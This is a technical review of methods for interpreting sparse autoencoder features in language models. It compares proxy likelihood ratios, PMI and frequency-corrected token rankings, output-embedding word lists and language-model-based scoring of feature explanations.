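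The disagreement over the string "5'-TCT" is harder to assign. The feature is active on the characters '- before any DNA has appeared, which is a false positive under the hypothesis that the feature marks tokens *in* DNA. Bricken and colleagues consider this behaviour useful, because DNA normally follows this prefix and switching the feature off worsens the model's predictions of that DNA. That is a good reason to change the hypothesis to something like "DNA is likely to come next", but the researchers based the new hypothesis on the disagreements, so the same disagreements can't also test it.

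The feature also has a small fault, since it can miss the first few tokens of a sequence. In the example where the proxy was positive and the feature was off, the text was DNA and the feature became active on the next token. The DNA score also often starts a token late.

Many of the misses of the Arabic script feature, A/1/3450, occur where another feature is active. In the random examples, A/1/3450 is off on five instances of the prefix ال ("al-", the Arabic definite article), and A/1/3134 is active in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter into two bytes, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last byte, and A/1/3399 is active on the first.

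Several features divide the Arabic context between them, so this mismatch is not due to a flaw in the feature or the proxy. To test whether the dictionary as a whole detects Arabic, one should compare the proxy with the combined activity of all the Arabic features.

The weak activations on other text are more likely to be a fault of the feature. The proxy wrongly excludes spaces and punctuation in Arabic passages, which lowers the measured specificity. But the corresponding feature in transformer B, B/1/1334, is more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1, which suggests at least some of A/1/3450's weak activity is peculiar to that feature.

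**Hebrew script.** The Hebrew feature has all of these problems. It is weakly active on other text, particularly in other languages with non-Latin scripts, which is a fault of the feature. At strong activations, shared spaces and punctuation again largely explain the mismatch between the score and the activations.

A companion feature, A/1/1016, is active on the byte D7, which begins most Hebrew letters, and predicts the bytes that complete them. Bricken and colleagues think it may explain some of the misses. Its effect on the correlation could be large. If the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter in two and the main feature were active on only the second half, its sensitivity would be 50%, and its correlation could not exceed about 0.71 even if it made no other mistakes. The actual effect depends on how many Hebrew letters the tokenizer splits.

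**Base64.** The base64 correlation of 0.38 is the lowest of the four. Bricken and colleagues attribute it mostly to the proxy being too broad. Hexadecimal strings, for instance, get a positive base64 score, but the model has a separate hexadecimal feature, A/1/3817, that predicts them, so the base64 feature is correctly inactive there.

Splitting base64 among three features must also lower the correlation. A/1/2357 is mainly active on letters within base64, and A/1/2364 on digits. The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to interpret, but Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. To check this, they searched each feature's strongest examples for substrings that decode into printable characters, and found them only in those for A/1/1544.

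A/0, a smaller dictionary for the same transformer, has 512 features, and one of them (A/0/45) seems to be active on all base64 tokens. In A/1, three features cover approximately the same tokens, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Even for the same transformer, a feature's correlation with a fixed proxy depends partly on the size of the dictionary, because when a broad feature splits, each new feature covers less of the context.

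It isn't clear how much of the low base64 correlation comes from hexadecimal text and how much from splitting. One could find out by recalculating the correlation without hexadecimal text, and then again with the three features added together.

### Neurons and a second model

A sparse autoencoder's Arabic feature would add little if it just copied an Arabic neuron. To rule this out, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with those of each feature. They also tried picking the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction, but found this less reliable.

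The closest neuron to the Arabic feature, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers split its activations by the Arabic score, Arabic made up only a small part of the histogram. This control shows that the histogram doesn't make everything look specific. The same neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. The closest neuron to the base64 feature has a correlation of 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The closest neuron to the DNA feature is active mostly on other text.

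The Arabic feature is spread over many neurons. Twenty-seven of them have a weight of at least 0.1 in its direction, and the three largest weights are negative. The researchers searched for neurons with any Arabic among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example.

The comparison with transformer B helps to show whether the low correlations come from the features or the proxies. The base64 feature has a correlation of 0.38 with the proxy but 0.85 with its match in B. If the two features differed from the proxy only by unrelated noise, their correlation with each other would be the product of their correlations with the proxy, so it couldn't be above 0.38. The two features must therefore differ from the proxy in largely the same way. The same reasoning applies to the Hebrew feature, which has a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy and 0.92 with its match in B.

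Random error in the features is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, but this doesn't prove that the features are pure. The two transformers have the same architecture and training data, and the researchers trained both dictionaries with the same method. If this setup tends to produce a base64 feature with a particular second meaning, both dictionaries could contain that feature.

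These four features are also more reproducible than most. Across A/1, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in B is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons in the two transformers.

### A rule instead of a likelihood ratio

The same comparisons work with other kinds of proxy. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention layers. In a two-layer model, they found a feature that seemed to represent "'board' is next by induction". Induction here means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "board" after "black" because "board" followed "black" before.

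The context depends on the order of tokens that may be far apart, so the unigram and character models of Bricken and colleagues could not capture it. Kissane and colleagues instead wrote a rule as their proxy, which is positive on a token if the same token came directly before "board" earlier in the text, and negative otherwise. A rule like this needs no probability estimates, so it avoids their errors, but it gives weak and strong instances of the pattern the same score.

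Above the weakest activations, the feature was highly specific to the rule, and an expected value plot showed that most of its total activation came from tokens that met the rule. There were many false positives at low activations. Kissane and colleagues offer three explanations for them:

- The rule is too strict. Some of the false positives at medium activations were looser cases of "board" induction that it had missed.
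- The dictionary is too small. It has about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens, so a missing feature may show up as weak activity in several others.
- Superposition causes interference between features that share neurons, which should produce some weak activity on unrelated text.

The first of these explanations is the only one that attributes the problem to the proxy, and the only one that the researchers support with examples. All three may well be true, but the last two would fit almost any pattern of weak false positives, so they do little to support the interpretation of this particular feature.

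To measure sensitivity, Kissane and colleagues counted the tokens that met the rule while the feature was off. They found 68 in a million and read them all. Every one fitted the pattern, but "board" was clearly not a sensible prediction, often because the text contained a stronger pattern for another token. In one block of code, for example, "on" first comes before "Board" and later before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words. The feature seems to follow the likelihood of "board" more closely than the rule does.

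Sensitivity can't be calculated from the 68 misses without also knowing how many tokens met the rule. The misses would be 10% of 680 tokens but 1% of 6,800.

Kissane and colleagues also tested two rival hypotheses, which the comparison with a single proxy can't do. The first was that the feature detects induction in general. It would then be active throughout a random sequence of tokens that repeats, but it was active only where "board" came next. The second was that the feature marks places where the model expects "board". It would then be active after a sentence about a student running her fingernails "on a chalk", but it was inactive there until the researchers added an earlier "chalkboard".

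They used cruder rules for two other features. For questions beginning with "Which", the proxy is positive on the next ten tokens or until the first punctuation mark. For text about pets, it is positive on every token after the first word from a handmade list ("dog", "canine" and so on). Both features were highly specific at strong activations, but a broad proxy is easier to satisfy by chance. We can't conclude much from the pet feature's high specificity without knowing what share of all tokens its proxy covers.

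### Comparing distributions across concepts

All these methods test a feature against one context at a time. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare a feature's activations across several labelled concepts at once. One of their datasets consists of news articles about world events, sports, business and science. For each feature, they estimate the distribution of its activations within each concept and measure how far apart these distributions are.

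They use whole distributions because on/off measures can be too coarse. A feature may be active for both sports and business but always much more strongly for sports, so the strength of its activation still distinguishes the two.

The measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose there are k concepts, let fᵢ(x) be the probability density of activation x within concept i, and let m(x) be the average of these k densities. Fereidouni and colleagues define the divergence in terms of entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

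JSD = H(m) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ).

Writing out the entropies and collecting terms gives

JSD = (1/k) Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ(x) log₂ [fᵢ(x) / m(x)] dx.

The logarithm has the same form as the proxy score, but it compares the probability of an activation, rather than a string, within a context to its overall probability. The divergence averages this log ratio over the activations in each concept, and then over the concepts.

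For example, a feature might be strongly active on 90% of the texts in one concept and 10% of the texts in another, and weakly active on the rest. If the two concepts have the same number of texts, the feature is strongly active on half of the texts overall. In the first concept, a strong activation has a log ratio of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, and a weak one has log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53. The second concept gives the same average by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.53.

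Each concept makes up 1/k of the average, so the ratio fᵢ/m can't be larger than k, just as the ratio in the proxy score can't be larger than 1/P(context). This means the divergence can't exceed log₂ k. Fereidouni and colleagues divide the divergence by this maximum and take the square root, which gives a score from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), with the feature in the example scoring 0.73. They then average the scores over all features or neurons in a layer.

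They applied the measure to Gemma 2 2B and to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the news articles, Gemma's neurons scored 0.37 on average. The features of an SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.65, and those of an SAE with about 65,000 scored 0.71. SAE features also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets and in the DeepSeek model. Among SAEs of the same size, those with fewer active features per token scored higher.

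The calculation may exaggerate these differences, because Fereidouni and colleagues give a feature the maximum score of 1 whenever all of its activations belong to a single concept. A feature active on just one sports article would therefore count as perfectly separated. Larger and sparser SAEs tend to have more rarely active features, so this rule would raise their scores the most.

A feature can also score high without being specific in the sense Bricken and colleagues were looking for. A feature that is weakly active for business and strongly active for sports can score close to 1, although it responds to two unrelated subjects. The score covers only the concepts in the dataset, so a feature that separates sports from business perfectly may respond to base64 as well without its score changing.

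Fereidouni and colleagues use the same densities to calculate the probability of a concept given an activation. If all k concepts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives this probability as fᵢ(x) / (k m(x)). That assumption suits a balanced dataset, but it would greatly overestimate the probability of a context as rare as Arabic script. An activation 100 times more likely in Arabic than in other text would get a probability of 99% instead of about 12%.

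They tested whether the measure is useful in practice by trying to remove one concept from a model without disturbing the others. Their own method shrinks each activation in proportion to the probability that it belongs to the unwanted concept. Across the models and datasets, removal was more selective in layers with higher separability scores. The correlation was 0.77 for methods that partially suppress activations and 0.66 for setting whole neurons or features to zero. However, the data points include both ordinary neurons and SAE features, so some of this correlation could reflect other differences between the two groups.

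## Ranking tokens by how much more often the feature fires on them

The comparisons so far all start from a guess about what a feature responds to. Researchers without a guess can collect the tokens on which the feature is active and calculate how much more common each token is in that set than in the data as a whole. The tokens with the highest ratios may suggest a context hypothesis.

### Pointwise mutual information

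The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the token t and the feature:

PMI = log [P(t | feature on) / P(t)].

It is the proxy score with "feature on" in place of the context and a single token in place of the string. As with the proxy score, the two sides of the ratio can change places:

PMI = log [P(t, feature on) / (P(t) P(feature on))] = log [P(feature on | t) / P(feature on)].

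*Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) gives this identity for any two outcomes. Here it means that if a token is 100 times as common among the active tokens as in the whole dataset, the feature is active 100 times as often on that token as on tokens in general. A PMI of zero means that the token and the feature are unrelated, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often than they would by chance. Church and Hanks proposed the measure for pairs of words in 1990. Sketch Engine, a tool for searching large bodies of text, offers it as the "MI-Score", with base-2 logarithms.

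The calculation also works for a whole class of tokens. The Arabic feature A/1/3450 has an overall specificity of 81%, so its PMI is ln(0.81/0.0013), or about 6.4 nats. At its weakest activations, where specificity is 25%, the PMI is about 5.3. The highest possible value, for a feature active only on Arabic, is 6.6. A PMI of 5.3 therefore looks close to perfect even though three quarters of the tokens at that activation level are not Arabic. When a context is rare, a high PMI shows that the feature is connected to it but doesn't reliably show how specific the feature is.

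### Why rare words come out on top

Suppose a sample has a million tokens and a feature is active on 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. A common word occurs 50,000 times, and the feature is active on 100 of those, or 0.2%. The ratio of the two rates is 2, so the PMI is 0.7. Another word occurs 20 times, and the feature is active on 18 of those. Its ratio is 900 and its PMI is 6.8. A third word occurs once, and the feature happens to be active there. Its ratio is 1,000 and its PMI is 6.9, so it goes to the top of the list.

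The third word could easily rank where it does by chance. If 20,000 words each occur only once in the sample and are unrelated to the feature, the feature will still fire on about 20 of them. Those 20 will all score 6.9, the highest possible score for this feature, and rank above the word with 18 activations in 20 occurrences.

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, warned that mutual information estimated directly from counts is too high when the counts are small. A larger sample only partly helps, because most words in a vocabulary are rare. Features can be rare too. A feature active on fewer than one token in a million should have fewer than 40 activations in a sample of 40 million tokens, so every count in its token list is small.

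A common remedy is to exclude words below some minimum frequency. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, argue that this generally removes the worst cases but doesn't solve the problem, because the most extreme scores then come from the rarest remaining words. In the example, a minimum of ten occurrences removes the third word. But the feature will fire once by chance on about 1% of unrelated words with exactly ten occurrences, and each of those words will score 4.6, compared with 0.7 for the common word.

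### Tests and priors from corpus linguistics

Dunning's remedy is a test of whether the word is equally frequent in two groups, here the active and the inactive tokens. If the word makes up k₁ of the n₁ active tokens and k₂ of the n₂ inactive ones, the statistic is

G² = 2 [ln L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + ln L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − ln L(p, k₁, n₁) − ln L(p, k₂, n₂)],

where L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, p₁ and p₂ are the word's frequencies in the two groups, and p is its frequency in both together. (Dunning writes the statistic as −2 log λ.) G² compares how well the counts fit two separate frequencies with how well they fit a single shared one. For an unrelated word it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

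Dunning tried the test on pairs of neighbouring words in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. The top three pairs were "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year". When he ranked the same pairs by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the usual choice at the time, pairs that occurred only once dominated the top of the list, among them "write offs" and "wood pulp". PMI has the same weakness. The words "write" and "offs" each occur only once, so the pair's PMI is ln 31,777, or 10.4, while "the swiss", with 110 occurrences, gets only 1.8. The pair "natel c" gets 9.3, lower than "write offs", even though there is more evidence for it, since its words occur three times and always together.

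Monroe and colleagues compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The log of the odds ratio put obscure word stems such as "bankruptci" and "Chines" at the extremes. Their remedy starts with a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding imaginary occurrences αw of each word w to the real counts. With α₀ imaginary words in total, the smoothed log odds ratio between groups 1 and 2 is

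δ = ln [(k₁ + αw) / (n₁ + α₀ − k₁ − αw)] − ln [(k₂ + αw) / (n₂ + α₀ − k₂ − αw)].

They then divide δ by its standard error, which is approximately

√[1/(k₁ + αw) + 1/(k₂ + αw)].

The result is a z-score, which is low when the counts are too small to support the estimate. Using the words' overall frequencies as the prior also pulled function words' scores towards zero. On the Republican list, "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

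A simpler correction is normalised PMI (NPMI), which lowers the score of rare combinations by dividing the PMI by −log P(t, feature on). *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026), a paper on topic models, uses NPMI to rank the representative words of each topic, and the same method could rank tokens for a feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies NPMI to SAE features, but to find pairs that occur together in documents.

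Here are all four measures for the example. The z-scores assume that each group gets 1,000 imaginary tokens with the usual word frequencies.

| Word | Occurrences | Active | PMI | NPMI | G² | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common word | 50,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 41 | 5.3 |
| word with 18 activations | 20 | 18 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 236 | 11.3 |
| word seen once | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.4 |

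All three corrections rank the word with 18 activations first, but they disagree about the rest. NPMI still ranks the word seen once far above the common word. G² ranks it last, though its score of 14 would normally count as highly significant. The chi-squared approximation gives a probability of about 1 in 5,000 for such a score, while the true chance that a single occurrence coincides with an activation is 1 in 1,000. By z-score, the word is almost worthless as evidence because its standard error is so large. The prior alone would not have moved it below the word with 18 activations, since its δ is 13.1, against 8.4 for that word.

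G² measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. If the common word had 200 activations instead of 100, it would rank first with a G² of 280, even though its PMI would be only 1.4. A sensible procedure is to discard words with too little evidence, using G² or the z-score, and then rank the rest by PMI. It also helps to report each word's share of the feature's active tokens. In the example, the word with 18 activations accounts for 1.8% of them, and the common word, with 100, accounts for 10%.

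Both tests assume that tokens are independent. If the 18 activations all come from one document that keeps repeating the word, they are closer to one observation than to 18. The tests also ignore how strongly the feature is active. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) applies the prior of Monroe and colleagues to counts weighted by a probability for each occurrence, and one could weight occurrences by activation instead. But activations have no natural unit, so doubling them all would shrink the calculated standard errors without adding evidence.

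Another solution is to give rare tokens as many trials as common ones. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated system that does this by inserting candidate tokens into fixed templates and measuring the feature's activation on each. For one feature, "endforeach" was among the top two tokens in all six templates, although it did not occur in the available corpus examples. However, short templates can't reveal a feature that needs a longer context, such as several lines of a genome.

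### Frequency bias and word lists without a corpus

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, discuss a different effect of frequency, which they call frequency bias. They argue that explanations built from a feature's top-activating texts overemphasise repeated phrases and miss the broader topics the feature represents.

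Their argument uses a simple model of text in which a "discourse vector" represents what the text is about. The vector drifts by a small random step before each word and makes words that fit it more probable. Expanding the log-probability of an N-word text gives terms for the starting vector and terms for the N steps. Wu and colleagues interpret the starting vector as the text's one topic and the steps as N linguistic patterns. An SAE's training objective handles each token separately, so it doesn't encourage features to separate topics from patterns.

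The derivation counts one topic against N steps, but this doesn't show that patterns have more influence, because the topic affects all N words in the same equation. The steps are also just random drift, and calling them linguistic patterns is an interpretation.

The examples are better evidence. The five top texts for one feature all end in "Provide step", and the explanation of another is "CSV" repeated five times. But a repetitive list may be accurate. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used a deliberately strict definition and still classed 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 Small as dominated by one word and its variants, though this doesn't settle whether such features are only token detectors. PMI computed from a corpus wouldn't remove this kind of repetition either, because a feature that is active only on "CSV" has a high PMI with "CSV".

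Wu and colleagues instead look for the set of M words that has the most mutual information with the feature. After some simplification, they choose the words that maximise

Σ p(w | feature) log p(feature | w).

Since log p(feature | w) equals PMI + log p(feature), each term is the word's PMI plus a constant, weighted by p(w | feature), the probability of the word given the feature. The weight should help with the small-count problem, because it is tiny for a word seen once.

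However, leaving the constant in can favour words that have almost nothing to do with the feature. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible term is zero, and the term for an unrelated word can be very close to that. Suppose word A has p(w | feature) = 0.1 and p(feature | w) = 0.5, while word B has 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Word A contributes −0.07 and word B about −0.00001, so maximising the sum favours B, the irrelevant word. Using PMI in place of log p(feature | w) fixes this. If there are 65,536 equally probable features, A then contributes +1.04 and B approximately zero. Many of the published lists do contain related words (one begins "detect", "detective", "detected"), so Wu and colleagues presumably ranked them in a way that avoids the problem, but their formula doesn't show how.

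They also don't count words in a corpus. They estimate both probabilities from the model's output embeddings, the vectors eᵥ with which a language model calculates the logit of each token v. If W_c is the vector of feature c,

p(w | c) = exp(e_w · W_c) / Σᵥ exp(eᵥ · W_c)

p(c | w) = exp(e_w · W_c) / Σⱼ exp(e_w · W_j),

where v runs over the vocabulary and j over all features. An older approach just lists the words whose output embeddings have the largest dot product with the feature. Dividing by the sum over all features penalises a word that has a large dot product with every feature, much as PMI penalises a word that is common everywhere.

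### How the lists compared with top-activating text

Wu and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 8 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model. They compared their ten-word lists with two kinds of explanation based on activations. TopAct gives the five text spans that activate a feature most strongly, and N2G (Neuron-to-Graph) takes such spans and masks the words that contribute little to the activation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarized each explanation, then judged in a separate call whether the words or spans fitted the summary, using four grades. An explanation counted as successful if it got one of the top two.

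| Method | Success on features active in the validation data | Success on all features |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 67.39% | 66.98% |
| TopAct | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| N2G | 38.79% | 15.13% |

The large gap in the last column mostly reflects which features were active at all, because TopAct and N2G cannot explain a feature that never activates in the 12 million validation tokens. Dividing TopAct's two rates suggests that only about 39% of the features did activate. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and the advantage over TopAct there is 8 percentage points. Even there, the judge received different prompts, with ten words for one method and five spans for the others.

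The figures also imply that the word lists succeeded on about 67% of the features that were never active in the validation data, the same rate as for the active ones. The success rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether a feature is active there. It measures whether GPT-4o-mini rates ten words as related, which it will often do for words with similar output embeddings. Ten-word lists for random directions would have been a useful control.

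*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) proposes a more direct test. A language model writes new texts from the feature's description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. A coherent but wrong word list would fail.

Wu and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't rely on judging word lists. They used each set of explanations to choose safety-related features, held those features at a fixed level while the model answered, and measured how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) succeeded. The success rate was 81.6% without any defence, 73.2% with features chosen from their word lists, 80.6% with features chosen from N2G explanations, and 83.0% with features chosen from TopAct explanations. This suggests that their lists contain some information about how the features affect the model's output, but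 it doesn't show that the features are active on the listed words.

### What the output embeddings assume

Shu and colleagues divide methods for explaining features into input-based and output-based methods. PMI is input-based because it describes the tokens on which a feature is active. Output embeddings describe the tokens that a vector makes more likely to come next. Replacing corpus counts with output embeddings therefore assumes that a feature promotes the same words it responds to.

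A feature for a broad topic may fire on roughly the same tokens it promotes, since text about cooking is usually followed by more text about cooking. For many narrower features, the two sets of tokens differ. For the Hebrew feature A/1/1016, for example, PMI would list the byte D7, while the output embeddings would list the bytes that follow it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports 114 features in one late layer that promote or suppress tokens with a particular initial letter, which is the initial letter of the next token rather than the current one.

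Wu and colleagues take their features from layer 8, but the model applies its output embeddings only after 24 more layers have processed the vector. A dot product taken at layer 8 also ignores what those layers do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also interprets features from the tokens they predict, but it first checks whether those tokens are similar to each other and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of them. Features that fail the check don't get a semantic label.

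Finally, the softmax formulas treat dot products as correctly scaled log-probabilities. Training can give vectors this kind of property. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the objective of word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, has PMI as its best solution when the number of dimensions is unrestricted. This result doesn't apply to an SAE, which learns its vectors by reconstructing activations. Doubling the length of a feature's vector would sharpen p(w | feature) without changing the text the feature responds to. The formula for p(feature | w) also requires the probabilities of all features to sum to 1, although this SAE activates 20 features on every token.

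### Other rankings that correct for frequency

Ranking tokens by plain PMI seems uncommon in work on SAEs. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, write that existing analyses describe features almost entirely by lists of top-activating tokens or by decoder weights. Several recent papers use related corrections, though.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) labels features of a medical search model with TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency in a document by a measure of how rare the term is across all documents. Each label lists the terms with the highest average weight in the five documents and five queries that activate the feature most. One feature's label is "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised". "Recognised" is probably there by chance, so correcting for frequency in the whole corpus doesn't remove the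 small-count problem when a label comes from only a few texts.

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, use all the data. Their SAEs work on embeddings of whole documents, and they learn a word distribution P(w | k) for each feature k by fitting this probability for every word in a document:

0.3 P₀(w) + 0.7 Σₖ P(w | k) θₖ.

Here θₖ is the feature's share of the document's total activation, and P₀ is the unigram distribution. P₀ can account for common words such as "the", so they needn't be attributed to the features. Fitting all the features together is an advantage over PMI when two features are often active in the same documents. PMI may give both features the same words, while the fitted model can assign each word to the feature that predicts it better. But the method only shows which words occur in documents where a feature is active, and can't identify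 the token that activated it.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a frequency correction to rank features for a given activation vector, rather than tokens for a given feature. Each feature's score is its activation times log(1/f), where f is the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature that is active on nearly every token therefore scores close to zero, even when its activation is strong. The factor log(1/f) is also the highest PMI that any token can have with the feature.

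## Using a language model to supply the probabilities

Most context hypotheses, such as "text about fantasy games", have no alphabet from which to build a model of the context. A language model can supply the missing probability instead, because it predicts a text differently when first given a description of it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used this to test written explanations of SAE features. They call the method surprisal scoring, because "surprisal" is the usual name for the negative log-probability of a text.

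### Surprisal scoring

Let x be a passage and z a proposed explanation of a feature. A language model reads x once after z and once after a neutral text z₀. The explanation's *information value* for the passage is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀).

This is the proxy score, except that the explanation replaces the context and the neutral reading replaces the data as a whole. It is positive if the explanation makes the passage easier to predict.

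By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The information value therefore splits into one term per token:

Σₜ [log p(xₜ | z, x₁…xₜ₋₁) − log p(xₜ | z₀, x₁…xₜ₋₁)].

Here is an example with invented probabilities, for the explanation "text about fantasy games" and the passage "My wizard rolled a twenty".

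| Token | Probability after the explanation | Probability after the neutral text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| wizard | 0.01 | 0.0001 | +4.6 |
| rolled | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.7 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| twenty | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.2 |

The total is 5.5 nats, so the passage is 250 times as probable after the explanation. Most of the total comes from "wizard". The explanation adds little at "twenty" because the earlier words have already suggested a game. The unigram product does not account for earlier tokens.

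Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so they wrote the prompt as a document for the model to continue. It begins with an introduction to a description of a feature of text and a list of examples that contain the feature. Several completed cases follow, such as "Text related to banking and financial institutions" with three short excerpts about banks. The explanation being tested and the passage come after these cases. For the neutral reading, they replaced the explanation with "Various unrelated sentences."

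The neutral description only approximates the data as a whole. The prompt is still full of short excerpts, and the model's two sets of probabilities need not be consistent with each other. The likelihood ratio can therefore exceed the limit of 1/P(context).

### From information values to a score

A good explanation should have a higher information value on passages that activate the feature than on passages that don't. Paulo and colleagues measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

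Suppose three activating passages have values of 5.5, 2.0 and 0.3, and three non-activating ones have 1.0, −0.4 and −1.4. The activating passage has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. To compare their scoring methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind for each feature, drawing the activating ones equally from ten levels of activation.

Subtracting the neutral reading is essential because the highest values would otherwise go to the text that is easiest to predict, such as a standard copyright notice. The AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it is unaffected by an effect that is the same for every passage. It also ignores the size of the values. An explanation that raises the log-probability of every activating passage by 0.01 nats, and of no other passage, gets a perfect score although it barely improves the model's predictions.

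### The rival methods

Paulo and colleagues compared surprisal scoring with four other ways of testing an explanation:

- **Simulation**, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons, has a language model predict the feature's activation on each token from the explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- **Detection** has a language model read the explanation and five excerpts, and decide for each excerpt whether it contains the feature.
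- **Fuzzing** is similar, but each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are correct.
- **Embedding** scoring has a small model turn the explanation and the passages into vectors. It ranks the passages by their vectors' similarity to the explanation's, and the score is again an AUROC.

Incorrect marks in fuzzing have been made in two ways. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group that did most of this work, described marking the wrong tokens in excerpts that activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature explanations and scores, describes marking random tokens in excerpts that don't activate it. The second version is easier because a model can often reject an excerpt for being about the wrong subject without looking at the marks. Neuronpedia's score is the average of the share of correct marks accepted and the share of incorrect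 marks rejected.

Researchers developed these alternatives partly to reduce cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

To find out which scores agree with human judgement, they had people rate 81 explanations against 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per feature. The four ratings ranged from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between each method's scores and the average human rating. The last column gives each method's correlation with surprisal scores on a separate set of 800 explanations.

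| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.79 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 81 explanations. The rough 95% intervals are 0.13 to 0.52 for surprisal, 0.43 to 0.72 for detection and 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing. The gap between surprisal and fuzzing is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between surprisal and detection is less certain.

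### Why the likelihood method did worse

The human raters gave their top rating to explanations that accounted for the activating *tokens*. Fuzzing and simulation both test this. Surprisal scoring doesn't use the position of the activation, because it adds up the terms for every token in the passage. Paulo and colleagues give much the same reason for its low correlation with simulation. But detection doesn't use the position either, and it reached 0.59, so this can't be the only reason.

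The more important difference may be that detection uses the probability that the feature is on, given the passage and the explanation, whereas surprisal scoring uses the probability of the passage. Surprisal scoring therefore requires the model to predict every word in the passage, including the many unrelated to the feature.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "plus". Its explanation, which is about logical operators and conjunctions, got a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of only 0.43. They don't give its surprisal score, but the method could fail on such a feature. Suppose the explanation doubles the probability of "plus", which adds 0.7 nats to the passage's log-probability, and the change in the prompt's wording randomly shifts the log-probability of each of the other 31 tokens by about 0.2 nats. Together these random shifts typically come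 to 0.2 × √31, or 1.1 nats, which is more than the 0.7 nats from "plus". If the random shifts are the same size in passages without "plus", the AUROC is only about 0.67, even though the explanation is right. A model that judges the passage directly can avoid this noise by checking only for "plus".

An explanation about subject matter has an advantage because it changes the probability of many words at once. This would explain why surprisal and embedding scores agree closely (0.79), since embeddings also mostly reflect what a text is about.

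Another difficulty is that a grammatical explanation can be true and still have an information value near zero. A language model already gives verbs a high probability after a subject, so adding the explanation that the feature responds to verbs barely changes its predictions.

Paulo and colleagues point out that the method depends on the scorer's ability to adjust its predictions to the explanation, and they think their setup could be improved. They used a different version of the model for surprisal than for fuzzing, detection and simulation, which all used the instruction-trained Llama. Some of the gap could therefore come from the model rather than the method. They add that surprisal correlates least with the other scores, but their figures don't quite support this, since its average correlation with the other four is 0.47 and simulation's is 0.41.

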